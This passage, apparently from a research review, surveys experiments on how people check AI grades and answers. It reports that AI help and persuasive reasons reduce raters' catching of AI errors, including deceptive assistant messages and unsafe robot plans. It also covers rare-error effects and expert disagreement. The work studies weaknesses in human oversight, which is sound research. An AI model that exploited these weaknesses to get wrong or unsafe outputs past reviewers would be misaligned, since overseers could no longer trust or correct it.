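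Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but it is milder than what Jain and colleagues found. Jain's raters became less accurate where the AI was wrong, while Xu's did not, at least individually. One reason may be that Xu's raters got only about 19% of those items right unaided (calculated), so their accuracy had little room to fall. The second candidate could also help them when the first was wrong, though Xu and colleagues observed that people tended to focus on the first and discount the second.

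The direction of the small effect depends on how the answers are counted. When each item is scored by the most common answer among its three raters, people were right on 19 of the AI's 76 errors without help and on 17 with the two candidates (calculated from the paper's figures). So the experiment gives no good evidence that a second candidate helps or hurts people's ability to catch errors. The instructions allowed all raters to use the internet and other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively, so even the "unaided" answers may contain some AI help.

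In a test by the same team, GPT-5 mini broke each question into about nine subtasks, answered them, and asked the rater for input on those where its confidence was below 0.8, about one in five. It then assembled the final answer itself. Majority-vote accuracy rose from 37.5% to 62.5% on reading comprehension and from 45% to 55% on fact-finding, but fell from 50% to 8.3% on graduate-level science. Each of these groups contained only 12 to 20 items.

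On the 17 transcripts about possible deception, the assembled answers were never right. The question was whether the assistant's behavior was suspicious, so guessing would have got about half of them right. The model had split the task into questions about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and no subtask covered whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

Xu and colleagues say that subtasks avoided the over-reliance they saw with two candidates because raters didn't see the model's answers. But they also describe an interface in which each subtask displayed the AI's answer, so it is unclear what the subtask results show about hiding answers from raters.

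### The largest comparison: 3,957 items

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) is a much larger follow-up that includes more of the work an overseer of AI would do. It collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items. Raters decided, among other things, whether a household robot should carry out a task, whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, and which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. For nearly a third of the items, raters answered questions about cultural knowledge rather than grading anything.

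Each item received three ratings without help and three with each of two kinds of help. The first kind was up to three whole answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short reason. The team shuffled the answers and hid which one the model preferred. For the second kind, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split the task into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. The rater could edit any answer and reviewed the final result.

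On the cultural questions, Gemini answered 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it answered all of them. So raters were mostly checking a pre-filled form, much like the contractors who received CriticGPT's comments or the teaching assistants with their checkboxes.

The results below use the most common answer among the three raters. "AI" means Sonnet in the first row and Gemini in the second.

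| Kind of help | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Change where the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answers | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Subtasks | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but raters with help were right on far fewer of the items that the AI got wrong. The drop appears in individual raters' answers as well as in majority votes. With datasets weighted equally, individual accuracy on those items fell by 12.6 points with whole answers and 10.8 points with subtasks.

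### How the total hides the loss

How this happens is easier to see in item counts than in percentages. Out of 1,000 typical items, Sonnet gets 653 right and 347 wrong, and Gemini gets 634 right and 366 wrong. The table shows how many of these items the raters get right (calculated from the paper's figures).

| Items | Without help | With help | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet wrong (347) | 127 | 71 | −56 |
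| Sonnet right (653) | 498 | 546 | +48 |
| **Total, whole answers** | **625** | **617** | **−8** |
| Gemini wrong (366) | 132 | 80 | −52 |
| Gemini right (634) | 493 | 565 | +72 |
| **Total, subtasks** | **625** | **645** | **+20** |

For anyone who already has the AI's answer, the 48 or 72 additional correct answers are worth nothing, because the AI had those right anyway. The raters' contribution lies in the items where they are right and the AI is wrong, and help cut those by about 40% or more. Somebody who always knew whether to believe Sonnet or the raters could reach 78.0% accuracy with unaided raters, but only about 72.4% with raters who had seen its candidate answers. (Nobody has such knowledge. Shi and colleagues tried 260 setups for choosing between the AI and the raters, and even with the best rule for each, the average result was 0.3 points worse than always using the more accurate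 of the two.)

The effect of help on overall accuracy is

AI's accuracy × gain where it is right − AI's error rate × loss where it is wrong

For whole answers, the net change in accuracy is 0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1, or −0.8 points. If the AI were right 90% of the time and the gain and loss stayed the same, the net change would be +5.0 points, even though raters would be as bad at catching its errors as before. The gain and loss would probably change too, but the arithmetic shows how an experiment with an accurate AI can find that help improves people's judgment overall even when it makes them worse at catching the AI's errors.

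The robot tasks give an example of the lost corrections. Unaided raters correctly refused 89.7% of the detailed plans that were unsafe. They refused 81.2% when shown whole answers and 84.9% when shown subtasks. Their accuracy on safe plans rose, so at least part of the change was that raters were more willing to approve plans.

### Persuasive reasons and leading subtasks

Raters often didn't choose the right answer even when it was among the candidates. When Sonnet listed the right answer but preferred a wrong one, only 11% of the raters who chose from the list picked the right one on the deception questions, and 16% did on the questions about chatbot replies. Both were choices between two options, so picking at random would have given about 50%. Raters couldn't see which candidate Sonnet preferred, so they must have found its reasons for the wrong answer more convincing or misread the case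 in the same way.

In one deception item, a user asks which statement about eating disorders matches "my demographic trend", and the assistant picks one that is true only of men. When the user then asks about their gender, the assistant replies that it has no information. The reference answer is that the second message is deceptive, because it denies an assumption behind the first. All three unaided raters got this right. Sonnet's panel included the argument that the assistant was truthfully admitting what it didn't know, along with the correct reading. Two of the three raters who saw the panel chose the wrong answer.

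Subtasks can steer raters just as strongly. In another item, raters compared two replies to a user worried about streaming's effect on art. Gemini's subtasks, with its answers in parentheses, were to decide which reply validated the user's concern with more empathy and detail (B), whether both replies reused the same text (yes), and which reply was better overall (B). All three raters who saw the subtasks chose B, while the three unaided raters had correctly chosen A. The first subtask made validation the standard, although B's validation was generic and A engaged with the user's point. The last subtask repeated the original question with an answer filled in. Raters with the subtasks took 57 to 347 seconds, compared with 27 to 80 seconds without them, so they may well have felt they had examined the replies thoroughly.

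In a third case, raters made errors even though they had not been shown a wrong verdict. They had to identify a Danish film director from the birth years of two other people. Gemini had the correct answer, but its subtasks showed only intermediate facts. Each rater started from a different pre-filled fact and arrived at a different wrong director. Shi and colleagues picked all three examples from items where help had a large effect, so the examples illustrate possible effects but don't show how common they are.

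### Different models, different raters

The table doesn't show whether whole answers or subtasks are better, because each method used a different AI model. The team didn't have the resources to test both methods with both models. Subtasks, which used Gemini, gave the higher overall accuracy, but that could be due to Gemini, to the subtasks or to both.

Shi and colleagues also can't prove that help caused the losses. They call their results "observational condition comparisons" because they collected the conditions in separate studies and have no record that they assigned raters at random. Some groups were also small. Only 11 people rated the robot tasks without help, so a few unusually careful or careless raters could shift that comparison. Still, the same pattern appears with both methods and both models, and Jain and colleagues found something similar with separate groups working at the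 same time. Chance differences in recruitment could explain the pattern only if they made raters both better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong.

The team caught two mistakes that skewed its comparisons. An early version had about seven unaided ratings per fact-finding question but only about three with help, and a majority of seven is more accurate than a majority of three. On the cultural questions, the software discarded 25.8% of the unaided ratings because people had typed their answers in an unexpected format, but only 0.08% of the ratings from the subtask form. This difference in discarded ratings accounted for most of the apparent advantage of subtasks on those questions before the team corrected it.

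"Where the AI was wrong" refers to a separate answer from the same model, not to what raters saw. On fact-finding questions, the model could search the web when it answered for itself but not when it advised the raters. Sonnet got 81.2% of the test questions right with search. Raters who saw its candidates, written without search, fell from 80.4% to 53.3%. At least 17 of those 27 points must come from questions that Sonnet got right on its own (calculated), and the AI is counted as right on these even if its advice was wrong. The figures for the whole collection may therefore understate how much following bad advice lowers raters' accuracy.

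Errors in the reference answers, by contrast, make the loss of corrections look larger than it is. The team accepted datasets in which at least 90% of the reference answers were correct. In the worst case, with a tenth of them wrong and Sonnet right each time, 100 of Sonnet's 347 apparent errors would be correct answers, and raters would be right to agree with them. The team found one such case, in which raters seemed to have over-relied on the AI's warning that an agent had behaved suspiciously, but the transcript did contain the data theft the AI had described. The true loss could be noticeably smaller than 56 per 1,000, though errors in the reference answers are unlikely to explain all of it.

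### Can people tell a good justification from a convincing one?

All these displays combine an answer with reasons. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, isolated the effect of the reasons. They asked 19 university students to judge whether a model's answers to competition-style mathematics problems were correct. Each student saw eight problems with only the final answer and eight others with the model's full working. Half of the 40 answers in the pool were wrong, so a student who accepted every answer would have scored about 50%.

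The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the working. With about 150 judgments in each condition, the 2.7-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 9 points, or more because each student made several judgments. Showing the working could therefore help or hurt somewhat. The overall figures also don't separate wrong answers that students accepted from right answers that they rejected, a distinction that mattered a lot in the other experiments.

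These students also needed little help. They had passed a test on spotting errors in AI solutions, and they could evidently work out most of the problems in their heads, since the rules banned calculators and scratch paper. AI graders that had to reply without reasoning first needed more help. They were right 55.0% of the time when shown only the answer and 84.8% when shown the working. A justification may therefore be most useful to reviewers who couldn't otherwise judge the answer, but they are also the least able to notice when the justification is wrong.

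Zhu and colleagues then used AI graders to measure how much justifications help in general. They split right and wrong answers by whether a grader had judged them correctly before seeing the justification, then averaged accuracy over the four groups. A grader that accepts every answer scores 0.5, however accurate the model is.

More accurate models didn't score higher, and often scored lower. Training one small open model on preferences between responses made its errors in school mathematics harder to spot. When graders had accepted a wrong answer without seeing the justification, they caught the error after reading it 71.7% of the time before this training and 60.2% after. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training makes all responses more fluent, including wrong ones. The graders were AI models whose judgments agreed only moderately with the students', so the size of the effect on people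 is unknown.

Rewriting the justifications in a more professional or structured style didn't reliably help, but rewriting them using an outside fact-check did help on factual questions. With another small model, the fact-check raised the share of wrong answers that graders caught after first accepting them from 29.3% to 50.9%. The quotes in the experiment by Jain and colleagues may have helped for a similar reason, since they gave raters something to check the AI's conclusion against.

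## Review time, detection and false alarms compared

Labelers found more planted flaws in summaries when they had a list of AI critiques, but raters who saw an AI's verdicts and reasons caught fewer of its mistakes. These results conflict less than they seem, because one team counted flaws in the summaries and the other counted the AI's own mistakes.

In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2023), raters looked for problems in AI-written answers, some with AI assistance that pointed out possible issues. The majority of three raters detected 77% of the issues with assistance and 60% without it.

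In the table below, arrows run from the figure for people without AI to the figure for people with it, and a single figure is for people with AI. An empty cell means the researchers published no usable figure. In the last three rows, the share caught without AI is how often unaided people were right on items the AI got wrong, and false criticism is how often people were wrong on items the AI got right.

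| Experiment | AI output shown | Errors to catch | Share caught | False criticism | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Up to eight critiques | Planted flaws in summaries | 27% → 45% | 0.23 → 0.39 per summary (calculated) | 6.3 → 6.3 minutes |
| *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* | Possible issues | Issues in answers | 60% → 77% | | |
| McAleese and colleagues | Pre-filled critique | Bugs in programs | Higher with AI | Higher with AI | |
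| Tufano and colleagues, ChatGPT's review | Pre-filled comments | Planted flaws in programs | 50% → 50% | | 42 → 56 minutes |
| Tufano and colleagues, complete review | Pre-filled comments | Planted flaws in programs | 50% → 100% | | 42 → 57 minutes |
| Zouhar and colleagues | Pre-filled error marks | Garbled phrases the AI left unmarked | 56% → 71% | | 58 → 52 seconds |
| Riley and colleagues | Pre-filled error marks | Planted false marks | 71% to 82% | | 2% to 12% less |
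| Goulas and colleagues | Wrong score beside a correct list | The wrong score | 40% to 47% of the error removed | | |
| Awuah and colleagues | Score, after the evaluator's own | None known | | | 170 → 193 seconds |
| Lu and colleagues | Verdict on each criterion | Wrong verdicts | At most 73% | 4.0% → 2.4% of comments | About the same |
| Jain and colleagues | Verdicts, quotes and reasons | Wrong verdicts | 62% → 45% | 29% → 14% | |
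| Shi and colleagues, whole answers | Candidate answers with reasons | Wrong answers | 37% → 21% | 24% → 16% | |
| Shi and colleagues, subtasks | Pre-filled subtasks | Wrong answers | 36% → 22% | 22% → 11% | |

The false-criticism column has the most empty cells, seven of thirteen, and the time column has six. Only the experiment on summaries has figures with and without AI in all three columns, and its time figures come from an earlier round. The three rows in which people caught fewer errors with AI help all lack a time, so it is unknown whether those raters worked faster by deferring to the AI. Jain and colleagues report an average of 14.2 ratings per hour across their ten groups but don't break it down by display.

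False criticism of the work fell only for the economics essays. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, judge whether each piece of feedback was accurate, after checking its judgments against those of two researchers. Assistants with AI help wrote more feedback but fewer inaccurate pieces, about 85 compared with 112 (calculated). However, many of the AI's comments were guiding questions, which contain few claims that could be false.

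### Why an average would mislead

Eight rows show the share of flaws or errors caught both with and without AI. Five are for flaws in the work, where the change with AI ranges from 0 to +50 percentage points, and three are for errors in the AI's answers, where it ranges from −14 to −17 points. The average change across all eight, a gain of about 7 points, is not typical of any row.

Even among the five, the denominators differ. The 45% for summaries is a share of all planted flaws, whether or not the AI had listed them. The 71% for translations is a share of only the phrases the AI had left unmarked. The 100% for the complete code review is a share of only the flaws already on the list, so a reviewer could reach it by submitting the list unread.

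Majority votes add another complication. If three raters each detect an issue with probability p, independently of each other, the majority detects it with probability

3p² − 2p³

By this formula, the climate raters' 60% and 77% correspond to about 57% and 69% for one person, a gain of 12 points rather than 17. The conversion is only rough because raters who see the same assistance don't make independent errors. Voting lowers rates that are below 50%, so the low detection rates in Shi's experiment look worse than those of a typical rater.

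The false-criticism figures also use different units. One is a count per summary, another is a share of comments, and the last three are shares of the items the AI got right.

### Does help go beyond the AI's list?

When reviewers have a list, the share of flaws they find depends on three quantities:

share found = L × k + (1 − L) × s

L is the share of flaws that the list includes, k is the share of listed flaws that reviewers keep, and s is the share of unlisted flaws that they find themselves. With ChatGPT's code reviews, L was 0.42, but s was so low that developers found no more of the planted flaws than they did alone. With the complete review, L was 1, so there were no unlisted flaws to search for.

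For the summaries, L is unknown, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the list and how much from the labelers' own searching. Contractors using CriticGPT were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT alone, so they apparently reported few bugs that weren't already on its list.

In the clearest counterexample, evaluators with AI marks caught more of the garbled phrases in the translations than unaided evaluators did, even though the AI had marked none of those phrases. The climate experiment provides weaker evidence of the same kind. Raters who had used the assistance in earlier studies did better without it than raters who had never seen it, but this may be because they had learned what to look for or because the more capable raters had stayed in the pool.

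So help can also work for flaws that aren't on the list. But the garbled phrases were absurd and the sentences were short. In the code experiments, where the flaws were realistic and the work was longer, there is no sign that help led people to flaws the AI had missed.

### Deleting false items and adding missing ones

Contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own, which suggests that reviewers find it easier to remove false items than to add missing ones. But in two other experiments, reviewers added more items than they removed. Developers deleted an average of 1.7 of ChatGPT's issues and added 4.7, and translation evaluators removed about 0.3 of the AI's marks per segment and added about 0.4.

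Such counts depend on how much there is to delete or add. In segments where the AI had marked exactly one error, Zouhar and colleagues report that evaluators removed the mark 28% of the time and added at least one mark 19% of the time. Where the AI had marked four errors, evaluators added something 35% of the time, probably because bad translations contain more errors. (Moving a mark counts as both a deletion and an addition.)

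Detection rates are a better test, and two come from English-to-German translation. Evaluators in Riley's experiment deleted 70.8% of the planted false marks, while those in Zouhar's marked 71% of the garbled phrases that the AI had missed. People were therefore about equally good at removing false marks and finding errors the AI had missed when the errors were obvious and the text was short, though the evaluators and procedures differed.

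As the work gets longer, people probably become less likely to notice flaws the AI missed than to catch its false comments, because only the search for missed flaws takes more time. Developers in one experiment found only about one in seven of the flaws that ChatGPT had missed, but nobody knows what share of its false comments they deleted, so even that experiment can't show the difference directly. None of the experiments with people planted both kinds of error in the same material.

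### Time for the same output

People usually produce more with AI help, so comparing the time per piece of work can hide a time saving. In the summary experiment, labelers took just over six minutes with or without eight suggestions, but they listed 0.57 more critiques on average when they had the suggestions. Each additional critique took about a minute, so help would have saved roughly half a minute, or 9%, for the same number of critiques, although some of the critiques counted were false.

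Developers with the complete code review likewise spent less time per flaw but more time overall. They took 57 minutes to report about four planted flaws, or 14 minutes per flaw, compared with 21 minutes per flaw for those who worked alone.

The largest time saving comes from translation. Evaluators with AI marks took 52 seconds per annotation instead of 58, and they needed about 2,000 annotations to rank translation systems as consistently as unaided evaluators did with 2,500. That is about 29 hours of work instead of 40, a saving of 28%, though a consistent ranking isn't necessarily correct. AI marks also made the work easier to schedule, since the time an evaluator took typically differed from their own average by 32 seconds instead of 43.

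Simplifying the task can save as much time without any AI. *Error Span Annotation* reports that evaluators worked 32% faster when they marked only each error's location and severity, not its type.

When people give only a single grade, the amount of output is the same with or without AI, and in that case the AI slowed them down. Evaluators in Ghana took 14% longer per essay when they also saw GPT-4's grade. Time for equal output therefore fell mainly where the AI wrote comments or drew marks that people would otherwise have made themselves. None of the teams measured whether AI changes how long people take to catch the same share of errors with the same number of false alarms.

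### The same grade in itemized and holistic form

What the AI supplies and what the reviewer submits can each be itemized or holistic, so a comparison has to specify both. The experiments cover three of the four combinations.

| | Reviewer hands in items | Reviewer hands in one overall answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI gives items | Saunders, McAleese, Tufano, Zouhar (error marks), Riley, Lu | Zouhar (overall scores), Jain (verdicts with reasons), Gao (verdict with comments) |
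| AI gives only an overall grade | | Awuah, Jain (verdict only), Gao (verdict only) |

Jain's and Gao's experiments come closest to a direct test. Both varied what the AI supplied while people gave one overall answer. In both, people accepted the AI's correct verdicts more often when they also saw the parts or comments. Only Jain's experiment included wrong verdicts, and people seem to have caught fewer of those when they saw the parts.

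Jain's figures for the bare verdict are minimums. If the true ones are close to them, people are about eight points more accurate with the itemized display when the AI is right and about eight points less accurate when it is wrong. They would then be more accurate overall with the itemized display whenever the AI is right more than half the time, so an organization that wants accurate final grades could prefer it. An organization trying to audit the AI would avoid it, because people would miss more of the AI's errors.

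Neither experiment isolates the effect of a plain checklist, because both added explanations along with the parts. The trial that Goulas and colleagues registered won't isolate it either.

Neither experiment let people correct individual items. The translation results suggest this matters, since AI marks helped evaluators mark errors but made their overall scores less reliable. An itemized grade could therefore help a teaching assistant who must confirm 35 verdicts but mislead a manager who reads the same list before approving or rejecting the whole essay.

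### Agreement between reviewers

Studies of checklists often report how well reviewers agree, which is easier to measure than detection because it requires no answer key. *Consultation Checklists* (Savkov, Moramarco and colleagues, 2022) shows how the two can differ. In this study, three clinicians evaluated 20 computer-generated notes of real consultations. Another clinician had listened to the recordings and listed every fact discussed, such as "headache" and "1 day". The evaluators used this list to mark each statement in a note correct or incorrect and each listed fact present or absent. A person wrote the checklist, so this wasn't a review of AI grades, but the evaluators shared a starting point, much as reviewers of AI grades do.

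The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In the earlier study in the table, clinicians worked from the recording without a checklist.

| Agreement on | No checklist (earlier study) | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Number of facts missing from the note | 0.374 | 0.969 |
| Number of incorrect statements | 0.541 | 0.726 |
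| Which facts were missing | | 0.739 |
| Which statements were incorrect | | 0.672 |

Savkov and colleagues warn that the two studies aren't directly comparable because they used different notes and different numbers of evaluators. Comparing the checklist figures with each other is more useful. The clinicians agreed almost perfectly on how many facts were missing (0.969), but much less on which ones (0.739). Two evaluators can each report five missing facts and mean different ones, so agreement on the total can hide disagreement about the items.

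The clinicians then listened to the recordings and could revise their verdicts on the statements. They changed only 3.91% of the verdicts, but 90 of the 106 changes were from incorrect to correct. These 90 were mostly false alarms caused by gaps in the checklist. In one example, a checklist includes that the patient was feeling cold but omits that they had to wear more clothes than usual. A note that mentions the clothes is accurate, but everyone who follows the checklist will agree that it is wrong.

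Gaps in a checklist can also hide omissions. When two clinicians wrote checklists for the same ten practice consultations, one clinician's lists contained only 78.3% of the items on the other's. If a note left out one of the remaining facts, evaluators using the list without it would not have counted it as missing. The published check covers only revised verdicts on statements in the notes, so it can't show how often this happened. Reaching the agreement also took time, since a checklist for a ten-minute consultation took about an hour to write.

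Better checking can even lower agreement. Suppose an AI supplies the same wrong verdict to two reviewers, and each independently catches it with probability p. The chance that they end up disagreeing is

2p(1 − p)

Two careful reviewers can look less reliable than two who approve everything, because the second pair never disagrees. If two reviewers each independently catch half of the wrong verdicts, they disagree on half of them. At a detection rate of 80%, they still disagree on 32%.

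In the Michigan trial, assistants with AI help gave more consistent scores than those without it, but this may not mean they caught more errors. Lu and colleagues also cite the high share of AI verdicts that assistants kept as support for using the same AI to score essays, though assistants may not have checked all of those verdicts. In the translation experiment, evaluators who saw AI marks agreed more with each other in their overall scores but less often scored the garbled translation below the intact one.

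## How far the results carry over to other reviewers, tasks and models

Most of the experiments contained far more errors than a good AI grader would make. The AI was wrong on about 40% of the sentences in Jain's main analysis and on more than a third of the items in Shi's collection, and every program in the main CriticGPT test had a known bug. The best models get only about one verdict in twenty wrong when they grade research reports, so someone checking their verdicts might look less closely after a while.

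### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which making targets rarer, with nothing else changed, raised the miss rate from 10% to 30–40%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage check in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

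In older vigilance studies, people watched for brief signals that they could miss by looking away. Screeners still miss rare targets even though, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, they can study an image for as long as they like. Reviewers can also take as long as they like to study an AI grade.

Most of the change is in the criterion, meaning people become more reluctant to say they have found something, while their sensitivity stays about the same. When errors are rare, that reluctance can reduce the total number of mistakes, because reviewers also change fewer correct verdicts.

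Inattention would have no such benefit. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and blame most of the misses on wandering attention (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

Reviewers of AI grades may not show the effect, because it seems to depend on feedback. In earlier experiments that Caruso and colleagues summarize, people looking for road hazards or a certain type of blood cell became reluctant to report them when they learned after each answer whether they were right. Without feedback, this shift disappeared. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people did the opposite and widened the rare category to include milder cases. Reviewers seldom find out which errors they missed, so they might respond to a nearly faultless AI by objecting to trivial things.

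The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and it also raised false alarms. Organizations that plant errors in AI grades to keep reviewers alert may get the same mixed result. The full title of *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* states that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

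### How much checking pays

Even a perfectly rational reviewer would catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, because checking costs time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works this out for someone who checks AI drafts. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error. A missed error costs c minutes of work later, and one that the reviewer finds costs R minutes to fix. Checking pays only when the AI's error rate is above

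break-even rate = κ ÷ (c − R)

and the best time to spend on each draft is then

κ × ln(error rate ÷ break-even rate)

In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, fixing it takes 10, and missing it loses 600. The break-even error rate is 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. The table shows the formulas' results for several error rates.

| AI's error rate | Best checking time | Share of errors caught | Errors missed per 1,000 drafts |
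|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 5 |

A detection rate from an experiment with 30% errors would greatly overestimate detection in work with 1% errors, even if the reviewers were equally conscientious. A better AI saves checking time, but the number of missed errors stays the same until the error rate drops below the break-even rate. An organization would need to check about 352 error-free drafts in a row to be 95% confident that the rate had dropped that far.

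In this model, trusting the AI too much does more harm than trusting it too little. If the true error rate is above 8.5%, a reviewer who underestimates it tenfold saves about 12 minutes per draft but misses ten times as many errors, for a net loss of about 33 minutes. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes. But the model leaves out false alarms, the main danger of too much suspicion, so the real difference may be smaller.

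Lijo has tested these predictions only on an AI reviewer, so the results aren't direct evidence about people. Claude Sonnet 5.5, an Anthropic model, checked short financial briefs and could look up each of nine figures at a stated cost. In 96% of reviews it looked up either every figure or none, whereas the formula recommends adjusting effort gradually. It switched between the two at a stated error rate somewhere between 2% and 5%. When it was told the error rate was 3% but the true rate was 30%, it made about seven fewer lookups than when it was told the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs rather than none. The briefs with a stated error rate of 2% contained no errors, so it's unknown whether the reviewer would have missed rare ones.

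The closest human result that Lijo cites comes from consultants who used GPT-4 on a task chosen to be too hard for it. They finished 18% to 30% sooner than consultants without AI, but only 60% to 71% of them got the right answer, compared with 84.5% of those without AI. They may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or the stakes may have been too low for them to bother checking.

### Attitudes to AI

Reviewers also differ from one another. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves. They scored each worker on the last seven of ten tables, where four of the figures were wrong.

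About a week beforehand, some of the workers had answered a survey on AI and automation. Those with a more favorable view missed more of the wrong figures, while the skeptics rejected more of the correct ones. The skeptics were also more accurate overall, but that may be because errors were so common. Suppose a skeptic catches 75% of errors and rejects 25% of correct figures, while an enthusiast catches 65% and rejects 18%. If four of every seven figures are wrong, the skeptic is right 75% of the time and the enthusiast 72%. If one in twenty is wrong, the skeptic is still right 75% of the time, but the enthusiast is right 81% of the time.

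The Greek teachers, by contrast, deferred to the AI's harsh score even though they afterwards rated the AI as less able than a colleague.

A single detection rate for "reviewers" depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose. Workers caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules to spot. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who didn't know those rules, and 79% of workers rejected it.

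The effort required to object also affects the results. Half of the workers had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer wrong figures, the result emphasized in the paper's abstract, but they also rejected fewer correct ones, and their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others. Reviewers will probably object more often, both rightly and wrongly, to an AI grade they can overrule with one click than to one they can overrule only by writing a reason.

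Whether the first three figures were wrong or correct made no clear difference to how workers treated the rest. If this holds elsewhere, reviewers may be slow to notice when an AI gets worse, for example after it moves to a new kind of work.

### Telling people that the AI errs

A warning is the easiest remedy for over-reliance, but its effect varies even when the task stays the same. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), people classified images of tissue by whether they contained more dark or light cells. A simulated AI gave advice on 60 images and was wrong on 10, all of the same kind.

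| Experiment | What people knew about the AI | Wrong answers where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% of the recommendations" are wrong | 13% |
| 1 | "80% of the recommendations" are correct | 20% |
| 1 | No information | 29% |
| 2 | General warning that AI can err | 17% (calculated) |
| 2 | No warning | 30% (calculated) |
| 3 | General warning that AI can err | 32% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% |
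| 3 | General warning, but no AI advice | 4% |

Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate instead of the accuracy, but the difference between 13% and 20% was not statistically significant. The general warning nearly halved the mistakes in the second experiment but hardly changed them in the third, which used the same task and wording.

The third experiment also raises a problem for Lijo's model, in which a reviewer who knows the true error rate checks the right amount. Most participants noticed that the AI made mistakes, and on average they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the actual 16.7%. They still followed the bad advice about a third of the time, even though checking an image took only a glance. Knowing how often an AI errs therefore isn't enough to resist a particular error.

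The AI's advice still affected people after the researchers switched it off. Those who had used it without a warning misclassified the same kind of image 24% of the time, compared with 15% for those who had used it with a warning and 6% for those who had never had its advice. Experiments in which people work with AI first and then alone may therefore underestimate how well they would have done if they had never used it.

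### Specialist work and newer models

Many of the experiments used reviewers without specialist knowledge and models that were weak by current standards. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* covers stronger models working on harder material. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 comments on 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The comments came from the journals' own referees and from three AI models that have since been superseded. The models could read the supplementary files, inspect the code and search the web.

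| Who wrote the comments | Share judged correct |
|---|---|
| The referee whom the scientists rated best | 93.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.9% |
| The referee whom they rated worst | 86.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.6% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82.6% |

AI comments were wrong or unclear 13% to 17% of the time. An AI review had about four comments, so if errors were independent, about half of the reviews would have contained at least one such comment. Newer models can evidently produce useful critiques of specialist work, but people still have to find the false ones.

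Some of those false comments are difficult to refute. In 37 remarks, scientists noted that the AI had said something was missing when the paper contained it. For instance, Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of future air quality had not corrected a known bias in climate models, but the paper devotes an equation and several lines to that correction. A teaching assistant can disprove such a claim about a short essay by rereading it, but these manuscripts averaged 8,820 words and often came with supplementary files and code. Disproving the claim can therefore take as much searching as finding a flaw the AI overlooked.

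Other comments were true but misjudged. GPT-5.2 wrote that a particle physics paper did not document its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. The scientist agreed that the details were missing but called the comment irrelevant, because CERN keeps that material internal. A reviewer from outside the field would have had no reason to delete the comment.

Automatic scoring can't yet replace such judgments for newer models. The same team built a benchmark in which an AI judges whether each comment is correct, significant and well supported. The AI judge passed 89% of GPT-5.2's comments, while the scientists had passed 59%. For Gemini 3.0 Pro, the AI judge passed 53% and the scientists 51%. The benchmark used new reviews, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 30-point gap for one model and a 2-point gap for the other.

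### When experts disagree about what is false

Two scientists independently rated the comments on 27 of the papers. For AI comments, they agreed 87.6% of the time on whether a comment was correct and 59.3% of the time on whether it was significant. Chance could account for much of the agreement on correctness, because two people who each accept 85% of comments at random will agree about 74% of the time.

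Such disagreement limits what any study of false alarms can measure. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI comments are truly false, and the expert who prepares the answer key misjudges 7% of all comments at random. Two such experts would agree 87% of the time. The expert would mark 156 comments as false, including 63 that are sound. A perfect reviewer who rejected exactly the 100 false comments would seem to have caught only 93 of the 156, or 60%.

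The problem grows as models improve. If only 20 of the 1,000 comments are false, the same expert would label about 87 as false, and a perfect reviewer would appear to catch only 21% of those 87. Studies of very accurate AI graders will need several experts per item, or some other way to determine which comments are false.

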